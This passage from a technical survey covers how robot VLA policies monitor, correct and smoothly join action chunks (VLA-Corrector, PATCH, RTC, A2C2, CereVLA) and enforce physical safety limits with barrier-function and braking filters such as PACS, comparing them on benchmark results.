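| The same, with guidance in a random direction | 61.9% | 4.12 |
| The same, with the computed guidance | 67.1% | 3.88 |

In this test, the monitor's timing added only 1.1 points, which may be chance. The computed guidance added another 4.7 points, while random guidance of the same strength did not help. Much of the benefit of truncation in the first table may therefore come from observing more often rather than at the right moment. The monitor is still necessary because it measures the error that the guidance corrects.

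With enough computing power, a robot could get a similar result without a monitor by re-planning more often. On MetaWorld, re-planning every 10 steps without a monitor succeeded 64.5% of the time, but it needed about four times as many policy calls as re-planning every 50 steps. Adding VLA-Corrector while still re-planning every 10 steps raised success to 72.4% and reduced policy calls from 20.4 to 17.6 per attempt.

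The test on RoboTwin 2.0 asks whether the monitor is worth its computing time. Running it raises the average computing time per control step, and a developer could spend that time on more frequent policy calls instead. Pan and colleagues therefore included a baseline whose shorter s gives almost the same time per step:

| Method | Success | Policy calls per attempt | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
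| s = 50 | 65.4% | 5.74 | 8.10 ms |
| s = 30 | 69.4% | 9.41 | 9.98 ms |
| VLA-Corrector, s at most 50 | 73.1% | 6.88 | 10.02 ms |

The monitor seems to add 7.7 points over s = 50, but shortening s to 30 gives 4.0 of those points for the same computing time, which leaves 3.7 for VLA-Corrector. With 5,000 attempts per method, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of guidance, and s = 30 may not be the best fixed value.

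On a real six-jointed arm, average success over nine tasks rose from 55.6% to 73.3%, with 20 attempts per task and method. Success rose by 8 percentage points on ordinary pick-and-place tasks and 17 on precise alignment. The largest gain, from 40.0% to 68.3%, was on tasks where a person moved the object or the target just before the robot reached it. The trials included no baseline with a shorter s and no version without guidance, so they do not show which part of the system helped. In some of the remaining failures, the person had moved the object out of reach or the gripper blocked the camera's view of it.

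The network also needs suitable training data. A network trained on LIBERO demonstrations raised MetaWorld success by 3.1 points, while one trained on MetaWorld demonstrations raised it by 10.0 points. Training on a fifth of the MetaWorld demonstrations brought no improvement.

### Mismatches that matter

Observed images can differ from the predicted ones without making the plan worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When to Trust Imagination* with a world action model, a policy that predicts future images together with its actions. Over 50 RoboTwin tasks, the policy succeeded 87.5% of the time when it executed all 64 actions in each chunk without a monitor, and 85.8% of the time when a gate made it re-plan if the cosine similarity between predicted and observed image features was too low.

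They then trained a network to judge whether the next actions were still usable. It receives the predicted images, the real image, the planned actions and the instruction, and learns from both good and failed segments. With this network, success reached 88.9%. The gain was larger on a real two-armed robot, where average success over six tasks rose from 61.7% to 75.0% and attempts took only 2.3 seconds longer. The simple gate differs from VLA-Corrector's rule, but its poor result suggests that a policy should not re-plan at every visual surprise.

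The opposite error is also possible, because a robot can match every prediction without making progress. *Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) monitors progress instead. A network estimates what fraction of the task the robot will have completed after the next few actions, and the system discards the rest of the chunk if progress is too slow. Suppose a task takes 200 steps on average and the robot is halfway through after 100. It then needs to gain 0.005 per step to finish in the average time. If the next 12 actions would raise progress from 0.50 to 0.52, the rate is only 0.0017, and the system re-plans unless its calibration for that task allows progress that slow.

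On 50 RoboTwin tasks, halving s from 24 to 12 nearly doubled the policy calls without raising success. The progress monitor used about a fifth more calls than s = 24 and raised success from 91.7% to 92.9%, and from 91.2% to 91.5% in randomized scenes. Among the tasks reported in detail, success rose most for opening a microwave, from 53% to 83%.

### Watching only the path ahead

VLA-Corrector computes one score from the features of the camera view, so a person moving at the edge of the table could raise that score. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the active chunk to work out which part of the image matters. It runs alongside a policy that predicts 100 actions at 30 Hz, about 3.3 seconds of motion, and needs a fixed overhead camera.

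The monitor divides the overhead image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and proceeds as follows:

1. It converts the planned joint movements into the path of the gripper, projects this path onto the image and widens it. The patches under the widened path form the corridor.
2. A network trained on normal runs predicts the features of every patch from recent images, joint positions and actions. Patches with improbable features get a high score.
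3. The monitor lowers the scores of patches where the arm, the gripper or a held object should be, so that the robot's own motion does not cause an alarm.
4. It averages the remaining scores over the corridor.
5. It triggers only after several consecutive frames with enough evidence, and it clears only after several frames without it.

Suppose the corridor covers 20 patches and a towel lands on five of them, raising each one's score from 0 to 0.8. The corridor average is then 5 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.2. If the towel lands outside the corridor, the average stays at 0.

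When a patch looks abnormal and the robot's motion does not explain it, PATCH stores the predicted features in its memory instead of the observed ones. This prevents a box left in the corridor from becoming part of the normal scene, which can happen with a lasting mismatch in VLA-Corrector's sliding window.

After an alarm, the robot holds its position and its grip, and the system keeps the interrupted policy's cached actions. If the robot's gripper is empty and it has a suitable skill, it clears the affected region itself. Otherwise, a second arm helps, or the system asks a person for help. Once the region has stayed clear for long enough, the original policy continues without a reset.

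Zhou and colleagues first tested the monitor on 400 recorded stretches of towel folding and of placing a cup on a rack. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm. Only the cases in the last column warrant one.

| Monitor | Normal run | Lasting change outside the corridor | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch changes over the whole image | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% |
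| The same, within the corridor | 5% | 4% | 91% | 97% |
| With predicted features added | 5% | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| Full PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |
| Monitor modelled on FIPER | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% |

The corridor removes most alarms about clutter outside it, but it hardly helps with a hand that briefly passes through it. The predictions, the self-motion filter and the wait for lasting evidence handle that case. However, the test favors PATCH, because the test's categories follow the same definition of a relevant event as the monitor.

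In 20 real disturbances, PATCH signalled correctly 18 times, resumed correctly 18 times and completed the task 17 times. The FIPER-style monitor signalled correctly 16 times but resumed correctly only 7 times and completed the task 6 times. It could detect that something was wrong but often failed to detect that the obstruction had gone. A system that pauses must reliably detect when it can resume, whereas one that truncates the chunk can call the policy again at once.

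### What each monitor can miss

| Situation | VLA-Corrector | PATCH |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper drifts or misses its grasp | Can detect it from the unexpected change in view | Is likely to miss it, since it discounts the robot's own motion |
| A held object slips | Can detect it if the view changes enough | May filter it out along with the expected motion of the object |
| Someone moves clutter away from the robot's path | May raise a false alarm | Ignores it |
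| An obstacle arrives and then lies still | Can react to its arrival, but has no lasting signal | Keeps signalling until the path is clear |
| The camera moves | May mistake the shift for a failure | Loses the match between the planned path and the image |

These entries are inferred from how the methods work, since nobody has tested the two side by side. Zhou and colleagues chose policies that succeeded over 90% of the time when undisturbed, so their trials provide little evidence about mistakes by the policy itself. Neither monitor relies mainly on force measurements, so both can miss a jammed part that looks correctly placed.

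Pausing a chunk and discarding it suit different events. If a towel blocks the path and someone removes it, the old plan is probably still good, so discarding it would gain little. If someone moves the cup, the old plan leads to the wrong place, and pausing only delays the mistake. PATCH's second arm can stand a fallen rack up again, but if the rack ended up a few centimetres away, the cached actions would still target its old position.

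Both monitors also fail to identify what they detect. PATCH treats a hand and a sheet of foam in the corridor as the same kind of evidence, though a robot should keep much further away from the hand. In *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026), a large language model that directs the robot writes a short monitoring program for each task step. The program can query a smaller vision-language model for a person's location, combine the answer with depth measurements, and halt the policy in the middle of a chunk if, say, the person comes within 0.3 metres. On a real robot, stopping took 0.24 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds for a decision by the large model.

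In simulated kitchens, they compared this with a system that consulted the same large model only between policy calls. In scenes that the robot could solve with no person present, it avoided all contact with the person in 81.3% of attempts, compared with 61.3% for the other system. The simulation paused while the models computed, which hides some of the delay. The real robot had no such pauses, and it completed 25 of 40 attempts in which a person blocked the arm or moved the target, compared with 5 of 40 for the other system.

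The large model also rewrites the program as the situation changes. For example, after deciding to wait for someone to pass, it needs a signal when the person leaves rather than a warning that the person is near. When it had to keep its first program throughout the attempt, the contact-free share in simulation fell back to 61.3%.

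## Correcting or replacing the remaining actions

After a monitor rejects the rest of a chunk, the robot has three options while it waits for the policy to deliver a new one. It can stop, continue with the old actions, or let a faster component correct them. Any replacement actions also have to fit the motion already under way.

### Why a direct switch can fail

The simplest way to replace a chunk is to start executing the new one as soon as it arrives. But the policy generated the new chunk without regard to the old one, and the two may follow different, equally good plans. In the earlier example of paths above and below an obstacle, the gripper is already rising when the new chunk makes it lurch downwards. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking*, saw a real arm oscillate and stall when it switched chunks this way during a sorting task.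 Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, recorded a switch while a two-armed robot folded a T-shirt, and the command for one arm joint jumped from −1.0 to −1.8 radians, a difference of 46 degrees.

Averaging the two chunks where they overlap makes the jump smaller, but the average of a path over an obstacle and a path under it can lead into the obstacle. When Black and colleagues added 100 milliseconds or more to the delay, averaging made their robot oscillate so strongly that it triggered its protective stop. According to *Physical AI*, the developers of the VLA model π0 also found averaging harmful and dropped it. Averaging is a particularly poor choice after an alarm. *Start Right, Arrive Right* (2026) points out that older chunks may continue the previous motion while newer ones correct it, so the average slows the recovery.

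On LIBERO, *FutureRTC* (2026) reports 77.6% success without delay. With direct switching, success fell to 70.3% at a delay of 5 steps and 56.2% at 20 steps. Averaging gave 68.4% and 59.7% at the same delays. Part of the loss comes from acting on older images, which neither method addresses.

### Real-time chunking

Real-time chunking (RTC), a method from Black and colleagues, generates a new chunk that continues the old one. It borrows from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. In RTC, the start of the new chunk is already known, because the robot will execute the old chunk's actions for those steps while the model computes the new chunk.

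In the running example, H = 50, s = 25 and d = 5. The robot sends an image at step 25, when the old chunk still has actions for steps 25 to 49. The new chunk covers steps 25 to 74, and RTC treats it in three parts:

1. **Steps 25 to 29, the first d actions.** The robot will execute the old actions here whatever the model produces, so RTC freezes this part of the new chunk to match them.
2. **Steps 30 to 49.** The old chunk has a plan for these steps, but there is still time to change it. RTC pulls the new actions towards the old ones, strongly at first and then more weakly.
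3. **Steps 50 to 74, the last s actions.** The old chunk does not reach this far, so the policy generates these actions afresh.

The weight of the old plan on action i, counting from 0, is

- W_i = 1 for i < d
- W_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)
- W_i = 0 for i ≥ H − s.

| Step | 25–29 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
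| Weight of the old plan | 1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |

As the policy turns noise into a chunk, RTC repeatedly estimates the finished chunk and compares it with the old actions. It multiplies each difference by its weight, then backpropagates through the model to find a change that would shrink the differences. A weight of 0.43 therefore scales the correction for that action; it does not mean that 43% of the old action is kept. The match is only approximate. With a small d and zero weight on the actions after the frozen part, the new chunk could still switch to another plan.

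The scheme requires d ≤ s ≤ H − d. The lower limit applies to all asynchronous execution. If s were above H − d, the old chunk would run out during the call. In the example, s can be anywhere from 5 to 45, and no value of s works if the delay exceeds 25 steps, which is half the chunk.

Black and colleagues tested RTC on six real two-armed tasks, such as striking a match to light a candle and plugging in a network cable. With RTC, the robot completed tasks just as quickly after they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, while a robot that paused between chunks became slower as the delay grew. RTC was faster even after they subtracted the pauses, which suggests that the robot also made fewer mistakes with RTC.

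### What a re-plan cannot change

The frozen actions limit how quickly an overseer can correct the robot through the policy. If the image at step 25 is the first to show a hand in the gripper's path, even a perfect new plan takes effect only at step 30. A gripper moving at 0.5 metres a second travels another 5 centimetres in that time. With d = 16, the longest delay in Black and colleagues' robot tests, it travels 16 centimetres. A monitor can avoid the wait for the next scheduled image by requesting a new chunk immediately, but that chunk still takes effect d steps later.

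The true distance is longer, because d is counted only from when the computer receives the image. On their robot, Wu and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds between the camera's exposure and the image's arrival, and another 15 between a command and the arm's response. With those delays and d = 5, a re-plan would take about 165 milliseconds to affect the motion, or 8 centimetres of travel. A stop command sent straight to the controller would take about 65 milliseconds, or 3 centimetres, plus the time to detect the hand. An emergency stop therefore has to bypass the policy and cancel the frozen actions.

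Shortening d helps with less urgent changes. Lu and colleagues generate the earliest actions in one step instead of ten and send them to the robot while the model finishes the rest.

The old plan also still influences the new one after step 30, which is undesirable if a monitor has just flagged the old plan as wrong. An overseer could set the later weights to zero for that one call. Black and colleagues found that such a "hard" version did somewhat worse than the soft one in ordinary simulated runs, so it would make sense to use it only after an alarm.

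Finally, the system has to guess d before the call starts. Black and colleagues use the longest of several recent delays. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a robot model, uses RTC with 32-action chunks and starts a new call every five steps. It uses the average of the last ten inference times instead. When a call takes longer than that average, it outlasts the frozen part, and the robot executes a few old actions that the new chunk was only softly constrained to match.

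### Learning to continue from a prefix

RTC's backpropagation lengthens the delay RTC is meant to handle. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) move this work into training. For each demonstrated chunk, they pick a random delay d, give the model the first d actions unaltered, and train it only on the rest. At run time, the model receives the old chunk's next d actions and continues from them.

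On a real robot, the training-time version reduced the time per call from 135 milliseconds to 108, which shortened the frozen part from about 7 steps to 5. Both versions had similar success and speed on two tasks, building a cardboard box and making espresso. In simulation, the training-time version did better when the delay d was 2 or more, and its lead grew with the delay.

The developer has to fine-tune the policy and choose the range of delays in advance. The real-robot policy was trained on delays of 0 to 10 steps, which covers delays of up to 200 milliseconds at 50 Hz. This version also has no soft constraint, so the policy can change its plan immediately after the prefix. An overseer can therefore change the robot's course sooner, but the motion may be rougher.

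Liu, Zheng and colleagues added a soft window to the training-time version. In simulation, a medium-length window reduced jerk at long delays by 9.6% but lowered overall success from 81.5% to 78.1%. With a shorter window, overall success was 80.9%. On the real sorting task, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the hard prefix, 8 of 10 with the soft window and 6 of 10 with neither. That is too few attempts to tell whether the hard prefix or the soft window works better.

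The time saved by the training-time version depends on the model. The original RTC took 2.6 times as long as ordinary generation with the small simulated policies that Liu, Zheng and colleagues used. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026), it took only 16% longer with SmolVLA, a VLA model with 450 million parameters. Most of SmolVLA's computation goes into processing the images and instruction, a step RTC does not repeat.

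### Correcting every action

RTC cannot use a new image to change the next d actions. Asynchronous Action Chunk Correction (A2C2), which Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) presented in *Leave No Observation Behind*, can adjust each action just before the robot executes it. At every control step, a small network outputs a correction, and the robot executes

planned action + correction.

If the plan is to move 10 millimetres right, but the latest image shows the gripper is already 3 millimetres too far right, a good correction is −3 millimetres, so the robot moves 7.

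The network receives the latest observation, the planned action, some of the policy's internal features and the instruction. It also receives the action's position k in the chunk, encoded as sin(2πk/H) and cos(2πk/H), because the image used to plan the chunk is older by the time later actions run, so they may need different corrections.

To train the network, the developer runs the finished policy on every observation in the demonstrations and stores the resulting chunks. The developer can then compare the demonstrator's action at step 30, for example, with the policy's predictions for that step from the images at steps 30, 29, 28 and so on. The network learns to predict the difference between the action and each prediction, while the policy stays unchanged. With SmolVLA, the network has 32 million parameters and takes 4.7 milliseconds per step on a laptop graphics processor, compared with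 101 milliseconds for a call to the policy.

Sendai and colleagues compared A2C2 with RTC on Kinetix, the simulator of throwing, catching and balancing tasks from Black and colleagues' work, with H = 8. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Delay d | Execution horizon s | Direct switch | RTC | A2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 78.1 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 75.7 | 80.2 | 87.8 |
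| 4 | 4 | 51.2 | 62.9 | 86.5 |

On Kinetix, A2C2 beats RTC by 23.6 points at the longest delay and by 7.6 points at a short delay with a long execution horizon. The paper's abstract seems to report the smaller gain as a LIBERO Spatial result. On that suite of ten tasks, in which an arm moves a bowl to a plate, Sendai and colleagues compared A2C2 only with direct switching. A2C2 raised success from 64.4% to 84.2% with s = 40 and d = 10, and from 72.2% to 81.6% with s = 50 and no delay.

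Agouzoul compared A2C2 and RTC on all four LIBERO suites. Without delay, RTC succeeded about 75% of the time and A2C2 about 70%. A2C2 led from a delay of d = 4 onwards, and at d = 20 it succeeded about 58% of the time and RTC about 20%. The comparison may not be fair to either method. Agouzoul gives s = 50 for chunks of 50, which would leave RTC no overlap between chunks, but also lists an execution horizon of 10 among RTC's settings. RTC beat the unmodified policy by about 14 points even with no delay to compensate for, so it may have re-planned more often.

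Kinetix also suits A2C2 unusually well. The small correction network receives an exact description of the simulated objects instead of camera images and trains on a million recorded steps per task. It might have learned much of each task by itself. Sendai and colleagues did not test the network without the chunks, so their results don't show how much the chunks contributed.

A2C2 is useful to an overseer mainly because it can respond within a single step. But it learns only from demonstrations, so if none of them include a hand in the gripper's path, nothing in its training would make it stop. It also changes actions after any check at the start of the chunk has approved them, so limits on speed or position have to apply to the corrected command.

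### Deciding whether to allow a correction

A correction can also ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. *CereVLA* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running the same starting conditions with and without corrections. A recovery is a run that fails without corrections but succeeds with them, and a harm is the reverse.

Their system generates a correction at every step, much as A2C2 does, and then decides whether to use it:

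1. A learned model predicts the result of one step with the planned action and with the corrected one. While the robot carries an object, the score is how much closer to the goal the correction would bring it. If the object would end up 90 millimetres away with the planned action and 94 with the corrected one, the score is −4.
2. A classifier uses the recent history to judge whether corrections are likely to help or hurt over five steps. Its training labels come from replaying five planned and five corrected actions from the same state and comparing the results.
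3. CereVLA vetoes the correction if both scores are below their thresholds and the predicted difference is large enough to matter.

After a veto, the robot executes the planned action for one step, and the comparison starts again. Zeng, Liang and colleagues stress that the planned action is only a reference and is not guaranteed to be safe. If both the planned action and the correction would hit a hand, CereVLA has no other action to choose.

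The table gives recoveries and harms per 100 attempts, relative to a policy that re-plans every five steps without corrections:

| Policy and suite | Every correction allowed | CereVLA | Re-planning at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 6.5 recoveries, 5.5 harms | 4.4 recoveries, 3.2 harms | 3.5 recoveries, 26.0 harms |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 2.0 recoveries, 1.0 harms | 3.25 recoveries, 1.75 harms | 2.0 recoveries, 8.5 harms |
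| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | 13.25 recoveries, 13.0 harms | 15.5 recoveries, 6.75 harms | 3.25 recoveries, 22.0 harms |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 11.0 recoveries, 7.0 harms | 9.5 recoveries, 4.5 harms | 22.0 recoveries, 10.5 harms |

With SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, the corrections changed the outcome of a quarter of all attempts but barely affected the success rate. The veto halved the harms. With π0.5, CereVLA's advantage over allowing every correction was half a point or less, which could be due to chance. Re-planning at every step did more harm than good in three of the four cases.

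VLA-Corrector, which truncates the chunk and guides the next one, produced 10.5 recoveries and 36.25 harms with SmolVLA on LIBERO-10. The method from *FutureRTC* performed about as badly, so the way both were set up for this policy may be the cause.

In a separate test on labelled corrections, the veto's two scores together kept all the useful ones but rejected only 53% of the harmful ones. CereVLA also accepts only tasks from a fixed list and measures progress by distances between known objects, so a new task would require new training.

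When a real robot arm had to put an orange in a basket, 23 of 40 attempts succeeded without corrections, 33 with every correction applied, and 36 with CereVLA. The difference between 33 and 36 could be due to chance, and the three sets of trials took place in separate batches. Corrections made the commands about 25% jerkier, and CereVLA's veto removed roughly a third of that increase.

### Smoothness, speed and freedom to change course

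Wu and colleagues tested six ways of joining chunks in 180 real attempts to fold a T-shirt. The acceleration and gap figures describe the commands to one arm joint:

| Method | Successes | Peak acceleration (rad/s²) | Average gap at a switch (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct switch | 19 of 30 | 744 | 0.154 |
| Blending old and new actions | 23 of 30 | 26 | 0.100 |
| RTC | 18 of 30 | 66 | 0.116 |
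| Training-time RTC | 19 of 30 | 393 | 0.063 |
| VLASH | 28 of 30 | 74 | 0.017 |
| Legato | 29 of 30 | 47 | 0.006 |

RTC made the motion much smoother than a direct switch but did not improve task success. The two best methods both involve training. Legato trains the policy to continue from the previous chunk, while VLASH gives it the joint positions the robot should have reached by the time the new chunk takes over. Blending had the lowest peak acceleration but larger gaps than Legato or VLASH, so a smooth command can still be far from the previous plan.

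These results come from one task, and each method ran with its own best settings, which ranged from one to three model calls a second. Legato sent commands at 50 Hz, while the others sent them at 30 Hz. The low scores for both versions of RTC may therefore not hold on other robots, but they show that freezing a prefix doesn't guarantee that consecutive chunks join well. Li, Han and colleagues likewise found that, with moving objects, continuity mattered more than low latency alone.

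The repairs differ most in how soon they can act and how far they can depart from the old plan:

| Repair | Earliest effect of a new image | Smoothness | Extra training | Room to depart from the old plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct switch | After d steps | Can jump | None | Complete after d steps |
| RTC | After d steps, with a slightly longer d | Usually smoother than a direct switch | None | None for d steps, then gradually more |
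| Training-time RTC | After d steps | Varied between tests | Fine-tuning the policy | None for d steps, then no explicit limit |
| A2C2 | At the next step | Not measured in these tests | A small network | No fixed limit, but it learns only from the policy's errors on demonstrations |
| CereVLA | At the next step | Jerkier than the plan, smoother than unfiltered corrections | A correction network, a predictive model and a classifier | Corrections of limited size; a veto restores the plan |

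Correcting the next action suits a drift of a few millimetres. But when the robot needs a different plan, a correction network can at best reduce the error until the new chunk arrives. A2C2 can in principle run on top of RTC and adjust the actions that RTC freezes. Agouzoul calls such combinations promising but did not explore them fully.

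## Enforcing physical safety limits on a chunk

A robot can finish its task and still endanger the person beside it. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran learned policies on a real arm that worked close to a person's hand or a model of a face. Without a filter, the arm completed the task in 79% of attempts but broke the safety limits at least once in every attempt. A monitor that correctly predicted task failure would not have stopped most of these attempts.

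A safety filter checks the policy's commands against a stated limit, such as keeping the gripper at least 5 centimetres from a hand, and changes any command that would violate the limit. A filter that acts on the next command can intervene before the frozen prefix of a re-planned chunk finishes executing.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, B, which is a number computed from the current state. It is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a distance limit, B can be the clearance, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the required distance. The filter allows an action only if

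B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(current state), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Under this condition, one step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining clearance. With 100 millimetres of clearance and γ = 0.2, the gripper may move 20 millimetres closer in the first step, 16 in the second and 12.8 in the third. If B starts positive and every action meets the condition, B never becomes negative. With γ = 1, the gripper may approach at any speed as long as each step ends on the safe side of the limit.

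If the policy's action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that meets the condition. AEGIS, the filter in *VLSA* (2025), does this for VLA models one action at a time and leaves safe actions unchanged.

B is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one permitted action. Distance to the nearest obstacle alone does not meet this requirement for an arm that needs time to stop.

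### One action or the whole chunk

Suppose an arm moves straight towards an obstacle with 100 millimetres of clearance. The policy's chunk contains ten actions of 20 millimetres each. From one step to the next, the arm can lengthen or shorten its movement by at most 10 millimetres. With γ = 1, different filters give these results:

| Filter | Movement at each step (mm) | Where the arm stops |
|---|---|---|
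| None | 20, ten times | It is 100 mm past the limit and still moving |
| Next action, B = clearance | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 10, 0 | 10 mm past the limit |
| Next action, B = clearance minus stopping distance | 20, 20, 20, 20, 15, 5, 0 | At the limit |
| Whole chunk | 10, ten times | At the limit |

The first single-action filter doesn't intervene until the arm has used up all its clearance, and by then the arm can't stop in time. Including the stopping distance in B fixes this, though the arm still brakes hard at the end. The whole-chunk filter accounts from the start for the full 200 millimetres that the ten actions add up to. It minimises the sum of squared changes to the actions, which spreads the braking evenly.

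Now suppose the arm can also move sideways, and would clear the obstacle by being 50 millimetres to one side by the fifth step. Shifting each of the first five actions sideways by 10 millimetres gives a total change of 500, while slowing all ten actions gives 1,000, so the whole-chunk filter's best solution is a detour. For a single-action filter on a head-on approach, the smallest change is to shorten the next movement. This can leave the arm stopped in front of the obstacle indefinitely, which is called a deadlock.

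English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply the barrier condition to a whole chunk while the policy is generating it. At each generation step, their method predicts the gripper's path and makes the smallest change to the chunk that removes any violation. The policy then continues from the corrected chunk, so it can adapt the rest of the motion. Each correction takes less than a millisecond for a chunk of ten actions.

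English and colleagues tested the method on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. It avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and completed the task in 81.6%, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. Looking further ahead may not explain the whole difference, because the method also corrects the chunk during generation and AEGIS does not. They also took the obstacle positions directly from the simulator. AEGIS normally estimates them from camera images, so if its figures were obtained that way, part of the gap is due to perception.

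Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, filter the finished chunk instead, at each chunk boundary. They argue that filtering one action at a time overreacts to small disturbances and makes the arm jitter. Their filter chooses new actions u₀ to u_(H−1) that minimize

Σ‖u_k − policy's action‖² + λ Σ‖u_k − u_(k−1)‖² + ρ Σ ξ_k,

subject to B(state k+1) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(state k) − ξ_k and ξ_k ≥ 0.

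The first sum keeps the chunk close to the policy's plan, and the second keeps the motion smooth. The slack ξ_k lets the filter exceed the limit, with a penalty weighted by ρ. The problem therefore always has a solution, but the limit is soft. For example, suppose the chunk is a single action with no smoothness term, γ = 1 and the arm is exactly at the limit. If the policy commands a 20 millimetre move past the limit and ρ = 30, the optimal solution still moves the arm 5 millimetres past it. In this case, ρ must be at least 40 to stop the arm at the limit.

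The evidence for this filter is a single case on a real robot. π0 had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and completed the task when the filter was on. The benchmark's simulated results all come from policies without the filter, but they indicate how much a filter could help. In the hardest tests of avoiding a hand that holds an object, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%. A filter that turned every collision into a success would therefore raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points. Most of the other failures came from poor paths or from reaching for the wrong object.

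That version of π0.5 was trained on collision-free demonstrations around obstacles. When Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations without obstacles, it collided in 60.3% of attempts, so a filter would have many more collisions to prevent.

Like other checks at the chunk boundary, this filter cannot respond to a hand that enters the path partway through a chunk. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) instead filters each command just before the arm executes it. Its filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them away from a sixth ellipsoid around the hazard. It tracks the hazard in the camera image and updates the hazard's position every five steps.

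In six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the filter reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small physical robot arm, the filter reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 attempts to 3 of 16.

### Braking along the planned path

PACS, the filter from Römer and colleagues, uses the whole chunk to plan the motion and also checks for moving people and objects between policy calls. It changes only how fast the arm moves along its path:

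1. PACS adds up the joint movements in the chunk to get a series of joint positions for the arm to pass through.
2. It computes the fastest smooth motion through these positions that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. This takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk.
3. Every millisecond, it makes a short plan to continue along this motion for a moment and then brake to a halt on the same path.
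4. It computes all the space that the arm could occupy during this plan and all the space that a person or object could reach in the same time. These are the reachable sets, and they allow for measurement error, sensor delay and the object's highest possible speed and acceleration.
5. If the two sets don't overlap, the arm continues. If they do, the arm follows the last braking plan that passed the check.

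The arm moves on only after PACS has verified a way to stop, so it always has a safe braking plan. The arm can speed up again when a later check passes.

Suppose a person's hand can move at up to 1.6 metres a second and the gripper needs 0.1 seconds to stop from 0.5 metres a second. While the gripper brakes, the hand could travel 16 centimetres and the gripper 2.5 centimetres. Adding 2 centimetres for measurement error, the gripper has to start braking when the hand is 20.5 centimetres away. The hand may still touch the gripper, but only after the gripper has stopped.

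Some tasks require contact with a person, such as taking a block from someone's hand or putting a fork in their mouth. PACS has a second mode for these tasks, which allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The limits were 0.265 joules for a hand that can move freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that could get trapped, and 0.001 joules near the eyes. If the arm's effective mass at impact were 3 kilograms, these limits would correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 centimetres a second.

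Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a control barrier function on three simulated tasks, with an object moving across the table. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 attempts per task:

| Controller | Lift a block | Move a can | Fit a square nut on a peg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual controller, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| PACS motion planning, filter off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
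| Control barrier function | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PACS, one action at a time, no contact allowed | 97 | 26 | 0 | 41 |
| PACS, whole chunk, no contact allowed | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, whole chunk, low-energy contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

PACS did about as well with the braking filter on as with it off. But switching from the usual controller to PACS's motion planning lowered success from 91% to 70%. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop in the nut task mainly to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint movements.

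In one task, a real robot arm had to sort red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with PACS, 77% without a filter and 43% with the control barrier function. Across all the real-robot tasks, the unfiltered policies broke the safety limits 56% of the time, while PACS had no recorded violations.

They attribute the difference to the barrier function pushing the arm sideways into positions that the demonstrations do not contain, from which the policy often fails to recover. PACS keeps the arm on the policy's path. The real-robot policies receive images and joint angles but not speeds, so their inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly. A policy that receives several past images could detect the change in speed, and might react badly if its demonstrations contain no pauses.

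The barrier function's 4% here is far below the 68.1% for AEGIS on SafeLIBERO. The policies and filters differ, but the obstacles probably matter too. SafeLIBERO's obstacles stand still, so one detour is enough, whereas an object that keeps moving can force the arm off its path repeatedly. PACS has trouble with stationary obstacles instead, because braking keeps the arm from hitting a box that stays in its path but never gets the arm around it. Römer and colleagues leave re-planning around such obstacles to future work.

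### Learning a safety value from failures

Some dangers can't be reduced to a simple formula like a distance. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) learns the boundary of the safe region from failed attempts, where "safe" means that the policy can be expected to complete its task. A medicine bottle slipping from the gripper would therefore count as unsafe, but a hand near the gripper would count only if it affected the task.

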